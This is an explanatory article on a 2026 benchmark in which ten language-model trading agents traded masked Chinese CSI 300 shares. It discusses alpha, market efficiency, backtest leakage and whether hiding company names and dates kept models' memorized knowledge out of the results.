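# Can AI models pick stocks? The Tsinghua study of ten models trading Chinese shares, and the evidence around it

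## The study, the headline, and what it means to pick stocks well

In May 2026, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese AI company Stepfun published *From Knowing to Doing*, which tests how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can trade shares. The test is called KTD-Fin, short for Knowing-To-Doing Financial Benchmark. Zhu and colleagues gave each of ten models a simulated account and had it trade the companies of China's CSI 300 index through a replay of January 2024 to April 2026, with company names and dates hidden. Five of the ten earned more than the index, but almost none of the gain came from choosing the right companies. Much of the study's method is designed to distinguish choosing shares well from making money in them. The investment writer Joachim Klement brought the result to a wider readership on October 14,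 2026, in a newsletter article titled *AI cannot pick stocks*. Klement (2026) thought the returns looked very good until the researchers removed the part that didn't come from stock picking.

### Market, style and selection

An index is a list of shares with a rule for weighting them. The CSI 300 consists of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, weighted by market value, so its return is roughly what an investor would earn by buying all 300 in those proportions and holding them. Anyone can do this, so the index is the natural benchmark for people or programs that trade in the hope of doing better.

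Beating the market over some period is still weak evidence of skill. Suppose a portfolio gains 20% in a year when the market gains 12%. Suppose also that the portfolio leaned toward shares that had already risen strongly, and that 7 of its 8 extra points came from such shares continuing to rise as a group. An investor could then have earned 19 of the 20 points without an opinion about any particular company, by combining an index fund with a mechanical rule for buying recent winners. The remaining point is attributable to selection, meaning that the recent winners in this portfolio did slightly better than recent winners in general.

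A style factor is a trait such as high volatility or a large recent rise in price. Shares that have the same trait tend to move together, so a portfolio can become heavily exposed to a style without its owner intending it.

What remains after the subtraction is alpha. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, derived the measure in order to estimate how much the forecasting ability of 115 fund managers had added to their returns. The idea was to work out what the portfolio's exposure to the market would have earned by itself, and to credit the manager only with the difference:

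alpha = portfolio return − [cash return + beta × (market return − cash return)]

Beta is the portfolio's sensitivity to the market; at a beta of 1, the two move one for one. If the portfolio in the example has a beta of 1, the cash return cancels out and its alpha by this formula is 20 − 12 = 8 points. Subtracting the style tilt as well lowers alpha to 1 point, though the trades are the same. Any figure for alpha therefore depends on what the analyst chose to subtract. The study subtracts the common movement of CSI 300 shares and nine style factors, and calls the daily remainder selection alpha.

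Research on mutual funds gives a good reason to subtract style returns. Earlier work had found funds with "hot hands", whose good years tended to follow good years. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, traced most of that pattern to momentum, the tendency of shares that rose over the past year to keep rising for a while. Common factors and fund expenses explained nearly all the persistence except the continued poor performance of the very worst funds. A later paper, *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence between 1994 and 2018, in part because the favorable styles no longer earned such high returns. A trader who looks skilled while a style is earning high returns may therefore look ordinary in the next decade.

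Professional investors now routinely make this split. MSCI's *Factor Models at 50* describes clients who hedge away unwanted factor exposures and let the stock-specific part drive their results. MSCI owns the Barra models, which the study's own models are patterned on.

Even the last point in the example may be luck. Suppose chance typically moves the stock-specific part of the return by 5 points a year in either direction. A manager who really adds 1 point a year would then need about 100 years of results before the average was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Over a couple of years, small alphas are therefore very hard to detect, though large negative ones are easier.

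### Why selection is hard

A share's price is set by people competing to work out what it is worth. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains that when a signal suggests a company's future value will be high, and the price does not yet include it, competing traders bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal. Anyone who later buys on the same signal pays the higher price and gains no advantage from it.

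Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, gave this idea its standard form, that a market is efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. The claim is stronger the more information it covers, so Fama sorted the tests by type of information. Weak-form tests examine whether anyone could profit from past prices alone. Semi-strong tests add all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits, and strong-form tests cover information that only a few people hold. An encyclopedia entry at Econlib also puts trading volume and other market indicators under the weak form.

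Klement describes the exercise as a test of how well models use "public information" to pick stocks, but the agents in the study had only prices, trading volumes and figures computed from them. That makes it a weak-form test in Fama's scheme. It uses the information that every trader should exploit first, according to the theory.

Fama found no important evidence against market efficiency in the weak and semi-strong tests available in 1970, but he also called the hypothesis an extreme one that nobody should expect to be literally true. He acknowledged that every test of efficiency also tests an assumption about risk, because a researcher must decide how much a trading rule should earn given its risk before saying that it earns too much. For example, past prices do seem to have predicted returns, an effect called momentum. This could mean that the weak form is false, or that investors were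 compensated for a risk that simpler models left out. The study doesn't need to decide between these explanations, because it attributes gains from momentum to style and measures the returns that remain.

Perfect efficiency also has a logical problem, which Grossman and Stiglitz described in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Research costs money. If prices already reveal what it would find, nobody earns back what they spend on it, so people stop paying for it. But then prices reveal nothing, and research becomes worthwhile again. Because neither state can last, their model settles in between, where prices reveal part of what informed traders know, and those traders earn just enough extra to cover their research costs.

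So stock selection earns a limited reward, which shrinks as more traders become informed. In the same model, prices become more informative when information costs less. If language models make a certain kind of analysis cheap for everybody, prices should absorb that analysis and leave little for any single user, so a language model could analyze stocks well and still have no alpha.

The other obstacle is arithmetic, and it holds whether or not prices are right. *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) divides investors into passive ones, who hold every share in market proportions, and active ones, who do anything else. If a market worth 100 billion yuan returns 12% and passive investors own 40 billion of it, they receive 4.8 billion of the 12 billion gain. The remaining 7.2 billion is exactly 12% of the 60 billion that active investors hold. If half of the active money earns 20%,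 like the portfolio in the earlier example, it gains 6 billion. That leaves 1.2 billion for the other half, a return of 4%. Before costs, active investors can beat the market only if other active investors fall behind it by the same total amount. Because research and trading are expensive, the average actively invested yuan ends up earning less than the average passive one.

Under Sharpe's argument, some managers can still beat the market after costs, provided they run a minority of the active money. Professionals as a group can also beat it if individual investors lose enough. Sharpe's standard for judging a manager is a comparison with a passive alternative that was really available and that the investor named in advance. Holding the CSI 300 comes close to meeting that standard.

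Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objected that Sharpe's equality holds only if the market portfolio never changes. In practice, companies issue and buy back shares and index providers change which companies they include, so even passive investors have to trade, and active managers as a group can gain from trading with them. The point is still disputed, and CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) agrees with Pedersen and argues that active management is not a zero-sum game. The objection means Sharpe's equality need not hold exactly, but it doesn't make it easier for a particular trader to know which share to buy.

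The arithmetic does not limit the ten models, because they traded in a simulation at prices that real investors had already set. They could not move those prices or take money from one another. All ten could have beaten the index, or none, so the even split of five and five is a coincidence.

### Language models as traders, and what they may remember

A language model only produces text. To trade, it needs a program that shows it its account, lets it look up market data, turns its reply into buy and sell orders, and records the results. The model and the program together are called a trading agent. On the next trading day, the agent receives those results and decides again.

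The quick way to test such an agent is a backtest, in which the agent trades on past market data as though the period were happening now. Live trading over the study's window would have taken more than two years, but the replay took one to three days for each model, including three repeat runs.

Finance researchers distrusted backtests long before language models, because anyone who tries enough strategies on the same historical data will find one that would have worked. They also worried about look-ahead leakage, the use of information from after the moment of decision. For example, a backtest leaks if it gives a strategy the corrected version of a company's accounts when investors at the time had only the first version. Careful researchers can prevent this by checking when each piece of data became available.

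Withholding documents published after the simulated date does not stop a language model from using later information, because the model may have learned it in training. Suppose the model's training text ends at the end of 2025 and the simulated date is March 2024. Even if the program withholds every article published after March 2024, the model may already have read about which companies did well over the rest of that year. Klement says the AI will indirectly "know the future", so its performance will look much better than it would outside its training window. An earlier post by Klement discussed a study in which AI forecasts of inflation got worse once the models went past the years they had read about.

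Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading. They treated the two routes as separate threats because researchers often guard against one and assume they have dealt with both. Of the 16 studies to which the question of memory applied, 11 reported no relevant safeguard or disclosure, five reported something partial, and none documented the matter fully. The reviewers chose their sample by judgment, so these counts don't represent the whole field. Poor reporting doesn't prove that any given result came from memory, but readers of those papers can't tell whether it did.

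The obvious remedies all have limits. Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not reliably work. Testing only on dates after the model's training cutoff is cleaner, but it relies on the developer's word for the cutoff, and the available history is short and may cover only one sort of market. As Xu and colleagues point out, performance could also drop after the cutoff because the market changed rather than because the model had no answers to remember. Zhu and colleagues kept a long window, which overlaps with what many current models have read, and replaced company identifiers and dates with neutral labels, a method they call masking. A model that sees only "asset 42" on "day 12" should find it hard to recall what happened to the stock next.

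### Who ran the study

*From Knowing to Doing* has first authors from Tsinghua who did the work as interns at Stepfun, a Shanghai start-up that builds large models and also employs the project leader. TechNode (2026) reported that Stepfun raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $718 million) in January 2026, the largest single financing in China's large-model sector in twelve months, and that Tencent was among the existing shareholders that put in more money.

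Stepfun's own model, Step-3.5-Flash, was one of the ten. Stepfun has an interest in how its model ranks against competitors, but the model finished behind the index and five rivals, so the ranking does little to promote it. The connection matters more for the masking experiments, because the team ran the full set of masking conditions only on Step-3.5-Flash, with a smaller comparison on three other models.

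## How the ten models traded Chinese stocks

Seven of the ten models came from Chinese companies: Stepfun's Step-3.5-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax's M2.7. The other three were American: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers connected each model to the same trading program and gave it the same instructions, market data and starting money, so any difference in results had to come from the models or from chance.

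### One trading day

At the start of each simulated day, the program sends the model a message containing the rules, the shares available that day, the agent's cash and holdings, and a table of recent market data up to the previous day's close. The message also includes the outcome of the agent's last orders and the gains of its portfolio and the CSI 300 index since the simulation began. It has no field for the reasons behind earlier trades, so it doesn't distinguish shares bought as long-term holdings from those bought for a quick gain.

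In the main version of the test, the agent can then do research with six read-only tools, which return information but cannot place orders.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Market context | Nothing | Index data and the trading calendar |
| Screen | Indicators to rank by, and how many shares to list | A ranked list of shares |
| Stock snapshot | One share and a period | Daily prices and volumes, with indicators |
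| Comparison | Several shares and the measures of interest | A side-by-side table |
| Portfolio state | Nothing | Holdings, cash, and shares it cannot sell yet |
| Risk check | A draft set of portfolio weights | Any broken rules, and the weights that would result |

The agent can use the tools in any order, up to 99 times a day, and decides when it has seen enough. It must then submit a decision in a fixed format that the program can read. Each order names a share, a direction (buy or sell), and either a number of shares or the weight the share should have in the portfolio. The agent must also give a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers used the confidence figures to check, for example, whether about 80% of the orders an agent placed with 80% confidence were followed by a positive return. The agent must submit a decision every day, but its list of orders can be empty.

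If the answer breaks the format, the program sends back the error and prompts the model again. The settings allow two retries, although the study's definition of its failure rate refers to three. If the last retry also fails, the program places no orders and the portfolio stays as it is. A model that often broke the format would therefore trade less, which is not always a disadvantage.

Trades go through at the next day's opening price, in the order the agent listed them. The prompt, which contains the same standing instructions for every agent, includes advice to list sales first so that there is cash for the purchases. The agent last sees prices at least one night before it trades. If a share jumps at the open, the agent pays the higher price, even if it would not have chosen to buy at that price.

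The researchers published a record of one such day, the first of a short test with Step-3.5-Flash. The agent looked up the market context, then screened the 300 shares for the 15 with the highest returns over the previous 20 trading days. After comparing candidates, it drafted a proposal to put 10% of the account, with a confidence of 0.85, into the top-ranked share, "asset_0001", which had gained 33.6% in 20 days. It proposed putting another 10% into "asset_0002", which had risen 9.96% in one day and 22.1% in five. The draft passed the risk check, and the agent submitted orders for five shares and kept some cash. Its stated reason was that shares with high momentum and low volatility dominated the market.

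The agent made this decision with four tool calls. A mechanical rule that bought the past month's biggest gainers would probably have built a similar portfolio, and the agent had no way to find out why these shares had risen. This is one day from one model, so it doesn't show how the other nine usually worked, but it does show that an agent could complete the task just by ranking shares by a single number.

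### Prices and volumes, but no news or accounts

For each share, the agents could see daily opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volumes, and indicators such as the return over 5 or 20 days, volatility, and drawdown (the fall from a recent peak). They had no news, company filings or accounts, analyst reports, or economic statistics.

Suppose two shares have each gained 27% in a month, one because the company doubled its profits and the other because of a takeover rumor that will soon prove false. An analyst who reads the news would treat them very differently, but the agents could tell them apart only by any differences in prices and volumes. The agents also couldn't judge whether a share was cheap, because that requires comparing its price with something like the company's earnings. Step-3.5-Flash sometimes made such judgments anyway. In one run with hidden company names, it bought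 a share partly because "current valuation is reasonable", although its data included no earnings figures.

The prompt may have contributed to this kind of confusion. It describes how news, report, announcement and search tools filter their results by date, but the agents had no such tools. The passage may be left over from a broader design, because the researchers plan to add news and filings in a later version.

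Leaving out text made it much easier to hide the companies' identities. A price series with a neutral label gives few clues to the company behind it, whereas an article about a liquor maker's record profits would be hard to disguise. But language models are best at reading large amounts of text, and an investor using one to pick shares would probably start with text. The study instead tested them on finding patterns in tables of prices, a task for which specialized statistical models have existed for decades.

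### Instructions and trading rules

The agent is prompted to "maximise the overall benchmark score", but the prompt doesn't define the score or mention alpha or style factors. An agent that bought a basket of recent winners was therefore following its instructions reasonably well, although any gain from the stocks' shared momentum would later count as style. Without short selling, it could hardly have hedged that exposure.

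The models did not have to trade. According to the prompt, "holding cash or maintaining the status quo is an acceptable decision" if an agent finds no identifiable edge. A run that never bought anything ended with a return of exactly 0.00%, so cash earned no interest in the simulation. Holding only cash therefore avoided losses, but a model that did so fell behind whenever the index rose.

An agent could also put its whole account into one share or spread it over all 300. Yet some of Step-3.5-Flash's explanations for its trades mention a 10% cap on any single share, and in one case it sold part of a holding because it had reached 10.38% of the account. The published prompts contain no such cap, and the settings for the main test allow one share to make up 100% of the account. Either the model applied a cap that nobody had set, or these examples came from runs with different settings.

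Each agent started with 1,000,000 yuan, roughly $140,000. It paid trading costs of 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, with a minimum of 5 yuan per order. The same rates appear in an example in *Portfolio Strategy*, a documentation page for Qlib, the Microsoft investment platform that supplied the study's trained models. That example assumes an account of 100 million yuan and trades at the closing price.

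The fee on 100,000 yuan of shares is 50 yuan to buy and 150 yuan to sell, so switching from one stock to another costs about 0.2% of the amount moved. That is little for an investor who trades a few times a year, but an agent that replaced its entire portfolio every week for 50 weeks would pay about 10% of the portfolio's value in fees. The 5-yuan minimum fee matters only for small orders. An agent that divided its million yuan equally among all 300 companies would spend about 3,333 yuan on each, and the minimum would raise its buying cost from 0.05% to 0.15%.

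Some of the other rules are specific to A-shares, the yuan-denominated shares that trade on mainland exchanges. The T+1 rule, for example, bars investors from selling a share until the trading day after they buy it. This rarely restricts the agents, because the simulation trades only once a day, at the open.

The limits on daily price moves have more influence. On the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, a share can rise or fall by at most 10% from the previous close. The limit is 20% on ChiNext and the STAR Market, the boards for growth and technology companies. When a share reaches its upper limit, many people want to buy and hardly anyone will sell, so a backtest that lets a strategy buy at that price is unrealistic. The simulation therefore doesn't allow a strategy to buy a share that opens at its upper limit or sell one that opens at its lower limit. To be safe, it sets the limits at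 9.5% for the main boards and 19.5% for the growth boards.

This rule affects agents that chase sharp rises. The 9.96% gain of "asset_0002" in the published example is almost exactly the most a main-board share can gain in a day. If such a share opens at the limit again, the purchase fails, but it goes through if the rise has stopped. So these agents tend to buy shares whose rise has paused and miss some that keep rising. Real investors in China face the same problem, so the rule makes the test more realistic.

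Because the rules ban short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less, an agent can gain far more by buying a share that rises than by avoiding one that falls. The average company makes up a third of 1% of the index, so an agent that correctly predicts the bankruptcy of a company that size and leaves it out ends up only about a third of a point ahead of the index. An agent that puts 10% of its account into a share that doubles gains 10 points.

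### Test periods and yardsticks

The main test covered 548 trading days, from the start of January 2024 to April 10, 2026. (Klement calls it a 16-month test, but it lasted a little over 27 months.) Each model traded through the period three times, with each run labeled by a seed. The researchers averaged across seeds when they split the returns into market, style and selection.

The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero. Repeats are still necessary because models that run on a company's servers can answer the same question differently, and small differences build up in a trading simulation. If a model buys a different share on the third day of one run, it has a different portfolio on the fourth day, receives a different message and makes different decisions from then on, so three runs of the same model may produce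 quite different records. Three repeats are enough to show that a model's results vary but not to measure the variation precisely. All three also use the same market history, so they can't show how a model would have done if Chinese shares had fallen instead.

Partly for that reason, the researchers also used ten short windows of about 43 trading days each, roughly two months, chosen to represent different market conditions. Short windows are much cheaper to run and less dependent on a single long trend, but two months is very little time to distinguish skill from luck. The researchers used these windows mainly to compare the same model under different test conditions in an identical market.

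The researchers compared the ten models not only with holding the CSI 300 but also with eighteen factor models, which are trained on past prices to rank shares. The factor models came from Qlib, a platform for AI investment research that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Qlib*. They include a simple linear model, decision-tree methods such as LightGBM, and neural networks such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. All were trained on data from 2008 to 2022 and validated on data from 2023, so none had seen the test period. The researchers kept Qlib's published settings for the CSI 300, which left them less room to tune the models until the results looked good. Fourteen of the eighteen beat the index.

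The comparison between these models and the agents tests trading decisions as well as forecasting skill. A trained factor model only scores each share, and a fixed rule turns the scores into trades. In the study, the rule was to hold the 20 shares with the highest scores, with a threshold to prevent changes that weren't worth their cost. In Qlib's standard example, the portfolio has 50 shares, and each day the program swaps the five with the worst scores for the five best that it doesn't yet own. Under the study's rule, the trained models couldn't put everything into one company or choose to hold cash, while the language models had to choose the shares, the size of each position, the amount of cash and the timing of every trade. A language model that ranked shares well but traded too often could therefore earn less than a trained model that ranked them less well. A further test could separate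 forecasting from trading by having the language models score all 300 shares and applying the same 20-share rule to their scores.

### Three modes, and one model that ran them all

The description so far covers the mode the researchers call open research, in which the agent investigates the market with the six tools. They also designed two simpler modes to see how an agent behaves when it has less to work with.

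In the memory-only mode, the agent receives a list of share identifiers, the state of its account and the rules, but no prices, volumes, indicators or tools. The prompt allows it to act on any view it has about an identifier. An agent given real stock codes might buy the distiller Kweichow Moutai because it remembers the company, but one given neutral labels has no basis for choosing a stock, so the sensible choice is to stay in cash. Trades in this mode therefore measure fairly directly how much a model relies on what it already believes about a company.

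The fixed-candidate mode adds market data and removes the search. The agent receives a table of candidate shares and can buy only from it. The prompt forbids using outside memory, news or common knowledge about real companies. Because every agent would have the same table, differences between models would reflect how they judge it. In open research, differences may also reflect which shares a model happened to look up.

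The researchers could combine each mode with any of four levels of masking: hiding nothing, only the company identifiers, only the dates, or both. This gave twelve combinations, which they could run over the long window and the short ones. Only Step-3.5-Flash was tested on every combination. The main results show the other nine models under just one, open research with both names and dates hidden. Three of those nine (GPT-5.5, Doubao-Seed-2.0 and Claude Opus 4.7) also traded with names and dates visible in the short windows.

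The researchers give computing time as the reason. If each of the twelve combinations took as long as the main one, a single model would need 12 to 36 days for the long window alone. Step-3.5-Flash was a natural choice for the extra work because it is Stepfun's own model.

Nine of the ten models have no runs in the fixed-candidate mode, which limits what we can learn about the differences between the models. An agent that does badly in open research may have looked up the wrong shares, misjudged the right ones, or chosen well and then traded too much. Fixed-candidate runs could have helped to distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

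## Whether hiding names and dates kept memory out

Masking names and dates is needed only if models have memorized past markets. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Memory varied a lot between models, with 2022 correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.06 for the small open model Llama 3.2 3B.

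In a second test, Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's ticker (its short stock-market code) and the dates, and asked whether the stock would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff, which is clearly better than a coin toss, and for 53.3% of the 137 after it. With so few announcements after the cutoff, the drop is only 1.2 times its standard error and could be chance.

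*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. When asked for the closing level of the US S&P 500 index on a given day since 1990, the model was off by an average of 0.61% for dates before the cutoff and 16.87% for dates after it. Its memory was best for large companies and recent years. In the decade before the cutoff, its month-end share prices were off by about 3% for the largest fifth of US companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. The CSI 300's companies are also large and the Tsinghua study's trading period is recent, so models have probably memorized similar information about them. But none of these three studies measured recall of Chinese share prices.

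Telling a model to ignore later information did little to keep memory out. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o in its system prompt to use nothing from after 2010, it still judged correctly whether US growth had exceeded 2.5% in 98.0% of the later quarters it answered, compared with 40% for quarters after its real training cutoff. Repeating the instruction in the question made the model refuse most of the later quarters, but a refusal doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. They also proved that forecasts about a period covered by a model's training data can't be used to measure its skill, because a correct forecast may be recall and a poor one may come from the model imitating a less informed forecaster.

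A model may remember a period without using that memory when it trades. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for the 2022 stocks did not improve when Wang added the real names to the data. In the earnings test, adding names raised the alpha of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.30 percentage points per announcement before the model's cutoff. After the cutoff, it lowered alpha by 0.22 points, though that figure is less certain. Names made hardly any difference to the other three models that ran the full test. How much memory distorts a trading test therefore depends on the model and the task, and researchers have to measure it by running the same agent with and without names.

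### Four levels of masking

The study used four levels of masking, which the researchers call bright, stock-blind, date-blind and blinded. The quotations in the table are from reasons Step-3.5-Flash gave for its purchases.

| Level | Share appears as | Date appears as | From a reason for buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real stock code | Real date | "Kweichow Moutai, liquor leader" |
| Stock-blind | Neutral label | Real date | "fundamental support remains strong" |
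| Date-blind | Real stock code | Day number | "low valuation, high safety margin" |
| Blinded | Neutral label | Day number | "20-day return +27.4%, low volatility 0.0255" |

At the start of a run, the program pairs every stock code with a label and every date with a day number. If a blinded agent requests the price history of "asset_0042", for example, the program looks up the real code, fetches the data, and replaces the codes and dates with labels and day numbers before passing the data to the agent. The agent therefore never sees a real code or date. When it places an order, the program translates the labels and day numbers back. Each label stays with its share for the whole run so that the agent can keep track of its holdings, and the program shuffles the labels before the next run.

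The program changes only the identifiers and dates. Returns and volatilities still come from the original prices, because the agents need real patterns to trade on. Wang also rescales every stock's price to 100 on the first day, since an unusual price level can identify a company. Zhu and colleagues describe no such step. They also leave visible the board each share is listed on, because the board determines the share's daily price limit.

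### What changed when the names disappeared

When Step-3.5-Flash saw real stock codes, it explained its trades partly with information that was not in its data. It called Moutai the "liquor leader", bought Yangtze Power as a "defensive utility", and bought a chipmaker because it expected the industry to recover. With both codes and dates hidden, it wrote only about ranks, returns, volatility, drawdowns and the gains or losses on its own holdings. It still mentioned industries and brands when only the dates were hidden, but hiding only the codes reduced this to vague phrases about valuation and fundamentals. Most of the outside knowledge it used therefore depended on seeing the company's code. This evidence is thin, because Zhu and colleagues printed 14 such reasons and gave no count of how common each kind was.

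The printed reasons also show less about memory of the future than they seem to, since none of them mentions anything that happened after the trade. An investor in January 2024 knew that Moutai was the leading liquor maker and that Yangtze Power was a utility, so using those facts doesn't require knowledge of the future. The researchers' best example of a remembered event is a purchase of the chipmaker SMIC, which Step-3.5-Flash justified partly by "the Oct-18 limit-up move", a rise to the daily price limit. An agent in the bright condition can look up daily prices with real dates, and a jump to the limit on October 18 would be easy to see there, although the researchers argue that the agent couldn't have recovered this date from price data.

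The returns provide a second comparison. The researchers reported Step-3.5-Flash's median return over the ten short windows, with five runs in each. The CSI 300's median return over the same windows was close to zero.

| Mode | Names and dates visible | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | −2.11% | −1.83% |
| Fixed candidates | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Memory only (identifiers, no market data) | −0.16% | 0.00% |

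In the memory-only mode, Step-3.5-Flash traded when given real codes and stayed entirely in cash when given labels. The study's introduction mentions a similar check, in which a model declined to trade in all 25 blinded trials. According to the introduction, the model had the same price figures as before. But Step-3.5-Flash did trade in both blinded modes that supplied prices, so the 25 trials fit the memory-only mode better.

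The masking clearly stopped trades based on a company's identity. Yet the trades made with names shown lost 0.16%. Step-3.5-Flash had nothing else to go on in this mode, so it should have made money if it had remembered which shares went on to rise. It seems to have remembered the companies but not their later prices, or at least not to have used the prices. The other two rows are consistent with this, since showing names raised one result and lowered the other, each by 0.3 points or less.

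Three other models did worse when the researchers hid names and dates. In open research over the same short windows, with three runs in each, GPT-5.5's median return fell from −0.15% to −1.43%, Doubao-Seed-2.0's from −2.97% to −4.07%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from −0.40% to −1.44%. These are drops of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points per window. The researchers gave no margin of error for the medians, and one point is a small difference for a share portfolio over two months.

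Trading costs may explain most of the difference for Claude Opus 4.7. When blinded, it placed no orders on only 2% of days, down from 20% with names visible, and its annual turnover rose from about 21 times the portfolio to about 74 times. At an average fee of 0.1% per trade, the additional trading would cost roughly 5% a year, or 0.9 points over 43 trading days. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 traded only slightly more when blinded, so fees can't explain their losses.

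Memory of later prices could explain these results, but so could ordinary knowledge of the companies. Splitting the results at each model's training cutoff can separate the two. An advantage that comes from remembered outcomes should vanish after that date, as it did for the Gemini-based agent in the earnings test. In another test by Wang, agents decided whether to buy stocks that had just fallen on bad news. For the agents that reasoned in several steps, the benefit of seeing names did not shrink after the cutoff. Wang suggests that knowing what kind of company fell may help. Zhu and colleagues pooled their ten windows, and only the last one, from February to April 2026, lies entirely after Step-3.5-Flash's cutoff, so their comparison can't show which kind of knowledge the three models lost.

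### Whether models could identify the shares

To check the masking, the researchers gave each of the ten trading models masked data for 200 combinations of a share and a date. The model had to name the date and the company, with up to five guesses for the company. The researchers counted a joint success if the right company was among the guesses and the date was within seven trading days of the true one. The last column of the table shows whether the model beat the index in the main trading test.

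| Model | Right company, first guess | Right company, five guesses | Date within 7 trading days | Joint success | Beat the CSI 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0% | 6.4% | 16.0% | 1.1% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 8.6% | 14.7% | 1.5% | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 0.5% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 1.5% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% | Yes |
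| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 0.0% | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | No |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.2% | 9.8% | 1.6% | 0.5% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Random guessing | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | |

No model named more than 3.0% of the companies correctly on the first attempt. With 200 questions, the true rate for the best models could be as high as about 6%, which would still leave nearly all the shares anonymous. The best rates are several times higher than chance, but the models may not have recognized any price histories. They were shown which board each share trades on, and for a STAR Market share that leaves far fewer than 300 companies to choose from.

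These rates are much lower than those for masked text. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls, GPT-4o still named the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It was right about 66% of the time for large companies in general and 31% for small ones. It also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen, along with the correct quarter, from a passage about production bottlenecks and plans for its design centers. GPT-4o did much worse with short, routine texts. From a single masked headline, it named the right company only 7.5% of the time, even among the largest companies.

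News summaries fall between these extremes. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models masked news about a company and asked them to identify it from four companies in the same sector. The models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%, and the researchers concluded that "masking hides names, not companies". Choosing among four candidates is much easier than choosing among 300, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

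Other researchers who mask text have accordingly lowered their expectations. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) describes a trading test on US stocks that replaces tickers with labels and masks products and executives in the news, but it does not claim to have blocked every leak. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes diagnosing the bias instead of trying to remove it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a more forceful method, which masks a text, tests whether a model can still identify the company, rewrites the text if it can, and tests again. The first step removes products, industries, places, dates and all numbers, which would leave an analyst little to judge. Zhu and colleagues will face the same trade-off between hiding a company's identity and keeping useful information when they add news and filings to their benchmark.

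A low identification rate is also limited evidence that hiding names and dates kept memory out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may draw on what it remembers about an industry or a period without being able to name the company. As a further precaution, Dehkordi and colleagues not only masked the news but also planned a test on articles published after the models' release. Xu and colleagues make the general point that failing to draw out a memory doesn't prove the model lacks it. For the companies in the study, the test makes large-scale recognition unlikely, but it can't rule out subtler effects of memory.

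### Dates were easier to guess

The models' date guesses don't fit very well with Zhu and colleagues' view that the test proves masking cuts the models off from their memories. GLM-5.1 guessed 16.0% of the dates to within seven trading days, more than eight times the chance rate of 1.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro also did far better than chance. With a margin of 90 days, GLM-5.1 was right 45.7% of the time, against 24.7% for random guesses.

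The researchers emphasize how rarely a model identified both the company and the date. That joint rate is low mainly because companies are hard to identify, and it would stay low even if a model dated the data fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the right company among its five guesses in 8.6% of cases and the right date in 14.7%. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right in about 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.5% it achieved. An agent that knows the date could benefit even without knowing the company's name, because it could remember what the whole market did next.

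The day numbers may themselves have helped the models work out the dates. In the published record of one trading day, the agent's data on day 0 ended on "day −3". That run began on Monday, April 1, 2024, and the previous trading day was a Friday, so the program evidently counts calendar days. Weekends and holidays then appear as gaps in the numbering. A closure of more than a week would suggest Lunar New Year or the National Day holiday in October, the two longest breaks in the Chinese trading year.

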